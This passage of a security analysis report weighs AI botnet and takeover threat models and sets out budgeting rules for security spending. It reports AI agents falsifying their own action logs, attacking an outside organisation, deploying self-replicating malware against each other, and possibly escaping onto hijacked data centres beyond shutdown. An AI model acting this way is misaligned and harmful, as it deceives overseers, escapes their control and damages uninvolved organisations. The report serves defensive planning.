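The July agents did try hard to hide what they had done. They researched ways to edit or delete the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful falsifications. All of these were small, and the investigators found them. But the agents were trying to deceive a scorer that wasn't checking. This gives security teams that rely on an AI agent's own log a reason to keep a separate record of what the agent does.

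Hiding also matters less than Martin's list of defences implies, because much of the internet is unmonitored. A hospital may notice strange traffic from its payroll server, but hardly anyone monitors a doorbell camera or a television. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice acted with Germany and Canada against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. A botnet of such devices could probably grow very large without being especially good at hiding, although it would have to attack monitored networks from the outside.

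### Who pays for the thinking?

Lee's objection about cost is the most original. Mirai's operators paid almost nothing for computing power, because each camera only had to run a tiny program and send traffic where they told it to. An AI botnet "has to think", as Lee puts it, and thinking costs money. Lee told Sabin that "it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the botnet uses a commercial model, the company that sells access can watch the account and close it. If it uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to buy or rent the chips and pay for the electricity.

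AISI's tests give a rough idea of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for taking over the Zero Energy network, which had no security team, was $168. At that price, attacking a million similar networks would cost $168 million, and real ones would often cost more. That is a serious obstacle to taking over the internet. But attacking 10,000 networks would cost under $2 million, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. Lee's argument therefore applies much more to how far a swarm could spread than to how much it could harm any one victim.

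The argument also assumes that the swarm pays for its own computing. OpenAI unintentionally paid for the attack on Hugging Face. The criminal Google described in September ran a group of AI agents on an organisation's hijacked cloud account, so that organisation presumably got the bill. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that an AI system acting for itself might arrange to run on an outside provider's machines, then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin. The people paying might not know it was there, and its developer could no longer turn it off.

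Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, puts the chance of Anthropic's most capable models extracting themselves and running in the wild at zero, according to Johnson, because the best models need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". He was answering Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic and said that nobody could unplug a deployed frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers.

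Tait's argument is stronger, since a model that needs a rack of specialised chips can't run on thousands of ordinary laptops. But "zero" goes too far, because Aguirre's scenario involves other people's data centres rather than laptops. Those data centres contain the machines Tait describes, and criminals already break into them for their computing power. Such an escape would be possible in principle but conspicuous, because the theft of that much computing power shows up quickly in a cloud company's accounts.

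| | Mirai, 2016 | OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | A frontier model that escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it runs on | Hijacked cameras and recorders | OpenAI's own computers | Rented or hijacked data-centre machines |
| Who pays | The devices' owners, in electricity | OpenAI | Whoever owns the account |
| Can it improvise? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quickest way to stop it | Seize the servers that send commands | End the agents' runs | Find and close the accounts |

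### Surviving removal

The hardest part of Amodei's warning to justify is that the botnet would be persistent. Johnson reports that Martin objected that the essay doesn't explain how the botnet would stay on the internet or escape law enforcement. Police and security companies have removed botnets for decades, usually by seizing the servers criminals use to send commands. Hutchins, who worked on several of these operations, argues in MalwareTech that old defences that don't require AI stop even the fastest attacks.

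The July swarm's attack faded when the agents' runs ended, which is an example of Lee's leash, although nobody stopped the agents on purpose. In earlier AISI tests, models were good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access. Those tests used older models, so they are a poor guide to what agents could do in 2027.

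Aguirre's escaped system would be harder to remove than Mirai because it could respond to attempts to remove it. If a cloud company closed one account, the system could open or steal another, and if defenders published a way to detect it, it might change whatever that method detected. A botnet without central servers is also harder to shut down. GameOver Zeus passed its commands from one infected computer to another, but police in several countries still disrupted it in 2014.

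People could also respond to a takeover with measures they would never use against ordinary crime. Cloud companies could shut down whole groups of machines, and internet providers could disconnect customers with infected devices. Both would be very expensive, and Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars might as easily describe the cost of recovering the internet as that of losing it.

### Does Anthropic's October study answer the critics?

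Anthropic returned to the subject a month after Amodei's essay, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026). The experiments tested whether a small model could copy itself across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Such a model could carry its weights as it spread, or download them again from a public site, and would then run on the hijacked devices.

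This is a direct reply to Tait and Lee. A heavily compressed model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) can fit into about 15 gigabytes. That is still too much for a television box with two gigabytes of free memory, but eight such boxes could hold it between them. Uploading it would take less than two hours, compared with two days for a 500-gigabyte model. The devices' owners would pay for the electricity, as they did with Mirai.

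In the tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication separately, but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models, in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security measures (The Korea Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns*, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards.

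The study answers some of the critics' objections much better than others. It plausibly explains where a swarm could get computing power without paying for it. It also weakens the objection about variety, although getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device is a different skill from breaking into one. On removal, it points out that such a botnet would have no central point to shut off. Its answer to Martin's question about how the swarm would get past working defences is much weaker, because the tests had removed some of those defences.

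Martin told Reuters that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make", and called the post an interesting technical paper "with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic does have an interest in the conclusion, because it keeps its own models' weights private and fear of small models that anyone can download mainly hurts its competitors. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more troubled, because a worm that can improvise ways into devices and has no central service to cut off might be difficult to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was reasonable to consider after the summer's incidents, but warned against treating it as a prediction.

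The larger difficulty is that the October study describes a different threat from the one in Amodei's essay. Amodei worried about a swarm more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Models that powerful need data centres, where somebody can switch them off. The small models in the study could avoid being switched off that way, but they are much less capable than the July agents and would run slowly on poor hardware. Taking over the internet would require a highly capable system that nobody could switch off. Anthropic suggests that a small replicator might break into data centres and acquire better processors, which would connect the two threats, but its experiments didn't show a small model doing this.

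Zhou and Freeman think their replicator might take days to double in number. If it started on one device and doubled every three days, it would be on about 650 devices after four weeks, whereas Mirai infected 65,000 on its first day. It would need 58 days to match Mirai's peak of 600,000. A slow start gives defenders weeks to notice the replicator and find a way to block it, provided somebody is monitoring televisions for infection. But the botnet is also easiest to miss during those weeks, and half of the 600,000 devices would be infected in the last three days.

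The study suggests that a hard-to-remove AI botnet of household devices is a realistic problem for the next year or two. It doesn't support the claim about the entire internet by September 2027, because nobody has yet shown how such a botnet would get into well-defended networks or become as capable as the models that Amodei fears. Faster progress would narrow the gap by making small models more capable and reducing the computing power that more capable ones need.

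### Short of the whole internet

Even if the critics who reject the takeover are right, defenders still have a good deal to worry about. Amodei spoke of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which means at least $200 billion. A swarm that did a tenth of that minimum would cause $20 billion in damage, twice the White House's estimate for NotPetya. It could plausibly do so by Madduluri's route through a few software providers, without holding any machine for more than a week.

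A botnet that kept reinfecting devices would be a serious problem even if it spread only among household ones. Anybody could clear the Mirai malware from a camera by restarting the camera and changing its password before another infected device found it. If an AI agent could look for another weakness after the password changed, the owner might have to wait for the manufacturer to issue a fix, and makers of cheap television boxes often issue none. Meanwhile, the botnet could flood a hospital's appointments website with traffic indefinitely, with no human operator to arrest or pay to stop the attack.

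Organisations that take no part in AI testing are also at risk. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to be targets. An agent can carry out such an attack without plans of its own if it has a badly chosen goal, working hacking skills and an internet connection. AI companies now run tests on tens of thousands of agents at once.

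Agents can also attack each other inside the company that owns them. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. The agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Anthropic designed the test to resemble behaviour that it says it had already seen in real use. Departments that each set up an agent without telling the others could produce the same conflict, and the company's security team would then have to trace the malware to agents that its own staff had installed.

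## How should a limited security budget be divided?

Most of a limited security budget should go on measures that are worth their cost against present threats. Some of the rest should go on defences that take years to finish, because a team that waits for certainty will finish them too late. Measures that would help only if AGI arrived should come last, unless the team thinks AGI is fairly likely within its planning period. The threshold for "fairly likely" depends on a few numbers, and a team can work out which ones matter without knowing any of them precisely.

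### The 37% ceiling

The ransomware attack in the earlier example carried a risk of $200,000 a year, which economists call the expected loss. A firm that spent more than that to prevent it would waste money. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a model in which the sensible limit is much lower.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) summarises their reasoning. An attack comes with probability t, succeeds with probability v and costs the firm ℓ, so the expected loss is t × v × ℓ. Spending an extra amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v). The firm should choose the z that maximises

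[v − S(z, v)] × t × ℓ − z

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. In practice this means spending until the last dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assumed that returns diminish, then studied two families of the function S. In both, the best z never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

The 37% figure is easiest to derive when each extra dollar removes the same proportion, k, of the remaining risk. If L is the expected loss before any new spending and z is the amount spent, the firm wants to minimise L × e^(−kz) + z. The best z is ln(kL)/k, so the best share of L to spend is ln(kL)/(kL), which peaks at 1/e when kL equals e (about 2.72). At that peak, the firm spends 37% of its expected loss to remove 63% of it, and any further dollar would cost more than it saved.

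In the ransomware example, the ceiling is about $74,000 a year. A firm whose controls work very well or very badly should spend less than that. If kL is below 1, even the first dollar spent saves less than a dollar, so the firm should spend nothing.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) analyzes a version of the model in which the best investment is zero both when a system is hardly vulnerable, because there is little to save, and when it is extremely vulnerable, because the money barely changes the outcome. James Mickens makes the same point in his joke about Mossad. But the model treats the size of the loss as fixed. A hospital that can't keep an intruder out can still reduce the loss, for example by keeping backups that the intruder can't reach.

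### Exceptions to the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb wondered whether the best investment might never exceed 37% of the expected loss. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a breach function for which it was 50%. By slightly relaxing Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, he found others for which it was close to 100%. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites a later proof by Yuliy Baryshnikov that the rule holds in general, but the proof requires that each extra dollar remove no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

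Real security products often break that condition because firms can't buy part of one. Suppose a $90,000 monitoring system would halve the $200,000 expected loss, while $45,000 would buy nothing useful. A firm with no better option should buy the system because it cuts the expected loss by $100,000, even though its price is 45% of the original expected loss.

The model also has a fixed chance of attack, although attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that a defender may do best by spending up to the full potential loss. In the ransomware example, that would be $4 million rather than $74,000. The paper concludes that Gordon–Loeb underestimates the right amount across a broad range of starting vulnerabilities. The extreme case is only a possibility in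 one model, so it does not justify spending $4 million. But AI is making each attempt cheaper, so it is less safe to assume that attackers will ignore a weak target.

A break-in can also harm people outside the firm, such as the companies that attackers reached with Drift's stolen tokens. According to the 2024 paper on startups, Gordon and colleagues later found that a firm counting these outside losses should increase its security spending by at most 37% of the expected amount. If a break-in at a supplier carries an expected loss of $1 million for its customers, the supplier should spend up to $370,000 more. It has little financial reason to do so unless a contract or a regulator makes it pay.

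None of these repairs helps much with AGI, because the model requires numbers that nobody has. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, the ceiling is $370,000 or $3,700 a year, depending on which probability the CISO guesses. A CISO also can't estimate the function S for an attacker nobody has observed. *SECAdvisor* (2023) describes a planning tool that uses Gordon–Loeb, and such a tool is reasonable for ransomware. With a guess about AGI as its input, it would produce a budget that looked precise but was no more reliable than the guess.

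### A rule that needs less

A simpler rule separates what a measure does now from what it might do later. Let c be its cost, a the amount it saves against present threats over the planning period, and b the additional amount it saves if AGI-level attackers arrive within that period. If the probability of their arrival is p, the measure is worth buying when

a + p × b > c

If a security measure's benefits without AGI exceed its cost, it is a no-regret measure, worth funding however likely AGI is. Sceptics and believers need to argue about that likelihood only for other measures.

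In an example with invented figures, a company has $1 million to spend over three years and two proposals that each cost $1 million. Extending multi-factor login to every employee and supplier would prevent $1.3 million in losses from present threats, and another $1 million if AGI-level attackers arrived. A dedicated AGI programme, with its own staff and specialised monitoring, would prevent only $0.1 million in losses from present threats, but $8 million in losses from AGI-level attackers if they arrived.

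| Chance of AGI-level attackers within three years | Login project saves | AGI programme saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.3m | $0.1m |
| 10% | $1.4m | $0.9m |
| 17% | $1.47m | $1.46m |
| 30% | $1.6m | $2.5m |

The login project pays for itself at any probability. The AGI programme pays for itself above just over 11%, and returns more than the login project above about 17%, where 1.3 + p equals 0.1 + 8p. Between those two figures, the company should buy both if it can find another million, and only the login project if it can't.

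If p were 20%, Ege Erdil's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, the AGI programme would be slightly ahead. But p is the chance that attackers will have such AI within the period, which is lower than the chance that some laboratory will. If the company thinks attackers would get it in time in only half of those cases, p falls to 10% and the programme isn't worth its cost. Reasonable people can disagree by that much, so in this example the purchase depends on the forecast.

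### What if the $8 million is wrong?

The company knows even less about b, the amount the AGI programme would save, than about the probability p, because b depends on how the attack would work and whether the programme would stop it. The programme is a better investment than the login project when p exceeds 1.2 divided by (b − 1), with b in millions of dollars. If the programme would save $4 million instead of $8 million, p must exceed 40%. At $16 million, p must exceed only 8%. At $2 million, the login project is better at any probability.

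By contrast, the login project's b hardly matters. If AGI-level attackers could bypass multi-factor login completely, the crossover would move from 17% to 15%.

A company that can't settle on one value for b can use the average, provided it can afford to lose the money. A programme with equal chances of saving nothing or $16 million has the same average as one that will certainly save $8 million, and so does a programme with a 90% chance of saving nothing and a 10% chance of saving $80 million. A single optimistic guess about a very large disaster can then justify the whole purchase, so a CISO should ask what the average would be without that guess.

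p and b may also be linked. If AGI-level attackers arrive in the first year, the programme's staff will barely have started, so it may save very little. If the team set b at $8 million because a finished programme would save that much, it has overestimated b in the scenario that made the programme look urgent.

### Buying the programme in pieces

Large programmes often contain a cheap part that does much of the good. Suppose $100,000 of the AGI programme would pay for restricting what the company's AI agents can open and for practising how to shut them off. This part accounts for all of the programme's $0.1 million in savings against present threats and $3 million of its savings against AGI-level attackers. The other $900,000 buys the remaining $5 million. With a fixed budget, the company should compare the savings per dollar. At a 10% chance of AGI-level attackers, and with separate backups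 added to the list, the invented figures are:

| Measure | Cost | a | b | Saving per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent limits and shut-off practice | $0.1m | $0.1m | $3m | $4.00 |
| Separate backups | $0.4m | $0.8m | $2m | $2.50 |
| Wider multi-factor login | $1m | $1.3m | $1m | $1.40 |
| Rest of the AGI programme | $0.9m | $0 | $5m | $0.56 |

A budget of $1.5 million covers the first three. The rest of the programme would now need a probability of about 29% to beat the login project, compared with 17% for the programme as a whole, because the cheap part had been making the expensive part look better than it was. Anyone who proposes or rejects an AGI programme should therefore have to price its parts separately.

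The savings can't be added together, because controls overlap. Once the company has separate backups, a ransomware attack costs it less, so multi-factor login saves less. The team should re-estimate a and b after each purchase. The rule also treats every dollar of loss as equal, which is wrong for a loss that would close the company. Most people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance.

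### Encryption and the cost of starting late

The rule doesn't yet account for how long a measure takes. Replacing today's encryption is the best worked example of lead time in security. Websites, banks and software makers rely on public-key cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic-curve methods, to agree on secret keys and to sign messages. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Nobody has built one, but cryptographers have designed replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should resist it.

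An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, so the deadline for replacing that encryption is earlier than the date such a computer arrives. Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, an organisation should start migrating when the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to migrate, exceed the years until the threat arrives. The two periods are added together because data sent on the last day before the switch must still stay secret for its full term.

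Suppose a clinic needs five years to migrate and expects a code-breaking machine in 14. If its patient records must stay secret for 25 years, the two periods add up to 30 years, so the clinic is already late. An eavesdropper who records a file today could read it for the last 11 of those 25 years. Starting the migration now can't protect that file, but it can protect later ones. A firm that also needs five years to migrate, but only holds contract bids that must stay secret for one year, has a total of six years and could wait another eight. If the machine were expected in six years instead of 14, the firm would need to start now.

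### The date moves

*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, an executive order President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, gives federal agencies until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems, and until the end of 2031 for digital signatures. The earlier deadline for keys fits Mosca's reasoning, because an eavesdropper can collect encrypted data before a capable quantum computer exists and decrypt it later, whereas forging a signature requires the computer from the start.

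The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published its own timetable in October in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). NIST would deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods at every approved key size after 2030, meaning it would advise against them without forbidding them (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It would disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

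That timetable lasted little more than five weeks. On 30 November Anthropic published mathematical results by one of its AI models on lattices, the structures behind the two main post-quantum standards. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the weakest versions of the standards. Older attacks need less computation, though they are also far out of reach. The new attack matters because it implies that if designers enlarged the standards in a certain way, security against quantum attack would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects the attack to improve,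 but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical.

In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) agreed that the algorithms do not break lattice cryptography. The panel advised organisations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far less effort than the new attack requires. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that one can still protect the data if the other fails.

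Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a more worrying joint statement, which said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it, but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their upgrades immediately, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026).

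On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

Only a small group knows what the companies disclosed, but Soghoian collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the methods the NSA told operators to remove that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for weaknesses that may have no practical use. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.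 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that, according to experts, there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

If Valsorda is right, the date in Mosca's rule no longer depends only on progress in quantum computing, and an organisation that estimated when a quantum computer would arrive would have estimated the wrong event. This is a good reason to use a range of dates in the rule. The clinic with 25-year records should start whichever date in the range is right. The firm with one-year secrets should at least find out where it uses the old methods, because it will need to know that whatever NIST decides.

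### Too slow or too fast

Waiting too long to adopt quantum-resistant encryption costs money as well as exposing secrets. Matishak and Martin report an NSA warning that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could later require "costly hardware replacement". DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

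Suppose a hospital is buying 200 network gateways at $5,000 each, and a version with replaceable encryption costs $5,500. The better version adds $100,000 to the bill. If the hospital buys the cheaper one and has to replace every gateway early, it will pay another $1.1 million. Under the decision rule, the better version is worth buying if the chance of early replacement is above about 9%. The hospital can make that judgement by asking whether the gateways will still be in use when the rules change, without knowing when the first quantum computer will arrive. Hospital equipment tends to stay in use for a long time.

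Replacing encryption in a hurry is also risky. Soghoian fears something like the year 2000 bug repairs without the years of planning and testing, and notes that a rushed change can take down important systems while it is under way. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most others to improve their general resilience and take "a measured approach". A small firm that postponed multi-factor login to replace its encryption this winter would probably make itself less safe.

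Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing keys and certificates, told Otto that the priority was "crypto-agility", the ability to replace an encryption method without disrupting the business. Hickman has a commercial interest in saying so, but the cryptographers' panel, which was reviewing the research, recommended the same thing. The lattice result strengthens their case, because an organisation that can easily change methods loses less if the new method also turns out to be weak.

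### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Warnings about AGI often use the quantum example, since in both cases defenders have to prepare for a machine that doesn't exist yet. The comparison holds as far as timing goes. If segmenting a large old network takes four years and AGI-level attackers might arrive in 2030, a company that wants to finish by then has to start now.

But the quantum threat has a known target. An engineer can list every place a company's systems use RSA and elliptic-curve methods, then replace them one by one. No such list exists for AGI, which might attack the same login pages as today's criminals, or a supplier, or the people who approve payments.

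The quantum threat also has a known remedy. November's result made that remedy look a little less certain, and Otto reports that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long run. Even so, a company can buy products that follow a published standard, and cryptographers around the world are trying to break that standard and will announce it if they succeed. There is no comparable standard for judging an "AGI-ready" product. In the decision rule, b is therefore fairly well understood for encryption but mostly guesswork for a dedicated AGI programme.

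The quantum example gives a CISO a reason to start slow work early, but not to buy specialised AGI defences. The joint statement tied the new urgency to AI models' ability to solve unsolved mathematical problems, so progress in general AI research ability has already changed what some security teams should do this year, whether or not anybody calls those models AGI. Teams that had planned to migrate in the 2030s because quantum computers were slow to arrive now have a second reason to bring the work forward.

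### Is it worth waiting to find out more?

Sometimes it is best to hold money back until the facts are clearer. Economists treat waiting as an option, because a company can still buy later if it waits but usually can't get its money back once it has bought. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon–Loeb model over several periods and finds that the prospect of a disruptive technology can lower the best level of spending today. A new technology may make existing defences obsolete or bring better ones.

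If the company puts the chance of AGI-level attackers at 15%, buying the invented AGI programme, still priced as a whole, has a net value of $0.3 million now. But suppose the company expects to learn much more within a year, with a one-in-four chance that its estimate will rise to 45% and a three-in-four chance that it will fall to 5%. If it waits and buys only if its estimate rises, the programme will then be worth $2.7 million. Since the chance of that is one in four, waiting has an expected value of about $0.68 million, more than twice the value of buying now.

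The calculation assumes that starting late doesn't reduce the programme's savings, but it often does. If a programme that starts a year late would save only $3 million against AGI-level attackers, waiting is worth about $0.11 million and the company should buy now. With these figures, waiting is better only if the late programme still saves at least $4.7 million of the original $8 million. Waiting therefore suits things a company can buy and switch on quickly, such as a monitoring subscription, but not rebuilding a network or training staff, because spending more later can't make up for the lost year.

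Delaying a purchase also makes sense only if the company will learn something in the meantime. In the encryption case, Soghoian says the people who know what the AI companies found are sworn to secrecy, so a CISO could wait a long time for the details. NIST's revised timetable should arrive sooner and will be easier to act on. With AGI, a company can watch for AI models that beat better-defended test networks, or for investigators reporting break-ins at firms that had the basics in place. But unless someone has the job of watching and the authority to release money when something changes, waiting is the same as deciding not to buy.

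### What companies spend

In July 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend $240 billion on information security in 2026, 12.5% more than the $213 billion it expected for 2025. That was nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so actual spending may well be higher. CISOs told a16z that they also plan to spend more in 2027. But a 12.5% increase is small compared with the growth in work, since the number of recorded software flaws more than doubled in 2026.

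In 2024 the White House estimated that federal agencies would need about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035 to switch to post-quantum encryption, not counting national security systems. Shorter deadlines have probably made that estimate too low. Officials could make the estimate because they could count the systems that needed replacing, but nobody has produced a comparable figure for AGI.

Gartner's forecast divides security spending into software, services and network security, with no separate category for AGI. A company that restricted its AI agents because it feared AGI would record the cost under identity management, along with routine costs such as password management. Total spending therefore doesn't measure how much organisations are preparing for AGI, and a low figure for "AGI security" would not prove that they were neglecting the risk.

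## Which defenders need to act now, and on what?

AI laboratories need to prepare for AGI now, because they store the models that spies would most like to steal and run the agents most likely to escape. National agencies should plan for it too, since only they can coordinate a country's response. Other organisations have plenty of urgent work, but nearly all of it is defending against attackers who already use AI and controlling their own AI agents. Small organisations often need help to do even that.

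### AI laboratories

A laboratory faces all three concerns about AGI: attackers with capable AI, agents that attack without instructions, and theft of a model's weights. Theft most separates it from other organisations. A frontier model takes months and a great deal of money to train, but a thief can copy it in the time it takes to move a large file. The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring. A stolen model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops.

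OpenAI's model weights became more valuable to thieves in September 2026, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", its top danger rating for hacking. A gang that stole Astra's weights could use the model's hacking ability without OpenAI seeing what the gang was doing.

The usual starting point for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways of stealing them, including bribing employees and tampering with equipment before delivery. They defined five security levels by the attacker that each level should be able to stop:

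| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One professional hacker | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

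At the middle levels, much of the laboratory's work is to keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, require two people to approve access, and hire outsiders to try to steal them. Nevo and colleagues thought no laboratory could reach level 5 without help from national security agencies.

Because a model's weights are a large file, a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the server that holds them. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, but a limit of ten megabits a second would stretch that to more than nine days, giving the security team time to notice. The limit would hardly affect customers, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind.

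The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give hackers substantial help and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Reserving the stronger protection for something close to AGI makes sense, but level 2 now looks low for models that could help hackers, because a model like Astra would be worth far more than $10,000 to a criminal syndicate.

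Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has reported more about how it contains its own agents. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI also monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, because the attack showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

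Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it is counted only from when somebody gives the halt order. In July the agents used their message board for five days, so the time it takes to notice trouble matters far more. A halt order also has no effect on a stolen copy, and none of the main headings in OpenAI's account is about theft.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing certain kinds of training. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI can't yet meet this standard itself, and calls it an "aspirational north star".

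Most of these promises are voluntary. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy for a model that reaches Critical is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. As worded, the policy could let OpenAI resume development after describing the controls but before installing them. The EU's AI Act does require frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, also covers some models in internal use, where the danger is that a model gets around its overseers. Covering internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test before release.

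Most of this is worth doing now for a company with a frontier model. Levels 3 and 4 would protect it from gangs and spies that already exist. Level 5 makes sense mainly if AGI is near, because a state might then spend $1 billion to steal a model. But that level takes years to build, so a laboratory that expects AGI by 2030 has to design its data centres for it now. A start-up that lightly adapts models anyone can download would waste money on these protections, since a thief could download the same models.

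### National agencies

Attackers with capable AI are an agency's most pressing concern, because the hospitals, banks and water companies it advises already face them. Runaway agents are also a concern, because if a swarm spread across a dozen cloud companies, each would see only its own part, and somebody would have to combine their information and persuade all twelve to act. Rehearsing that response is worthwhile now and would also help against an ordinary botnet. Agencies can also warn laboratories about foreign spies, which matters more as the models become more valuable.

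In 2023, the NCSC, CISA and agencies from other countries published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. It covers the design, development, deployment and operation of AI systems, and recommends that suppliers take responsibility for their customers' security. To address AI, NIST has been building on documents that security teams already use. Its draft *Cyber AI Profile*, from December 2025, divides the work into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI, and links each to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. NIST also plans to adapt its security controls for single AI agents and for groups of agents working together. CISOs can follow all of this advice even if they don't expect AGI.

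The agencies have fewer people to help anyone apply the guidance. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since January 2025, including staff who worked directly with infrastructure operators, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Utility Dive describes an internal report listing at least 998 employees who had quit, been laid off or been transferred. A rural power company that needs help working out which parts of the guidance apply to it may find that the person who used to explain this has left.

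Congress is divided over what to require of AI companies. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican have outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would make the companies publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. At a House hearing on 2 December, Republican Eric Burlison asked where existing laws were inadequate. He also doubted the value of a regulation that takes two or three years to write, when the technology will probably have changed by the time it applies.

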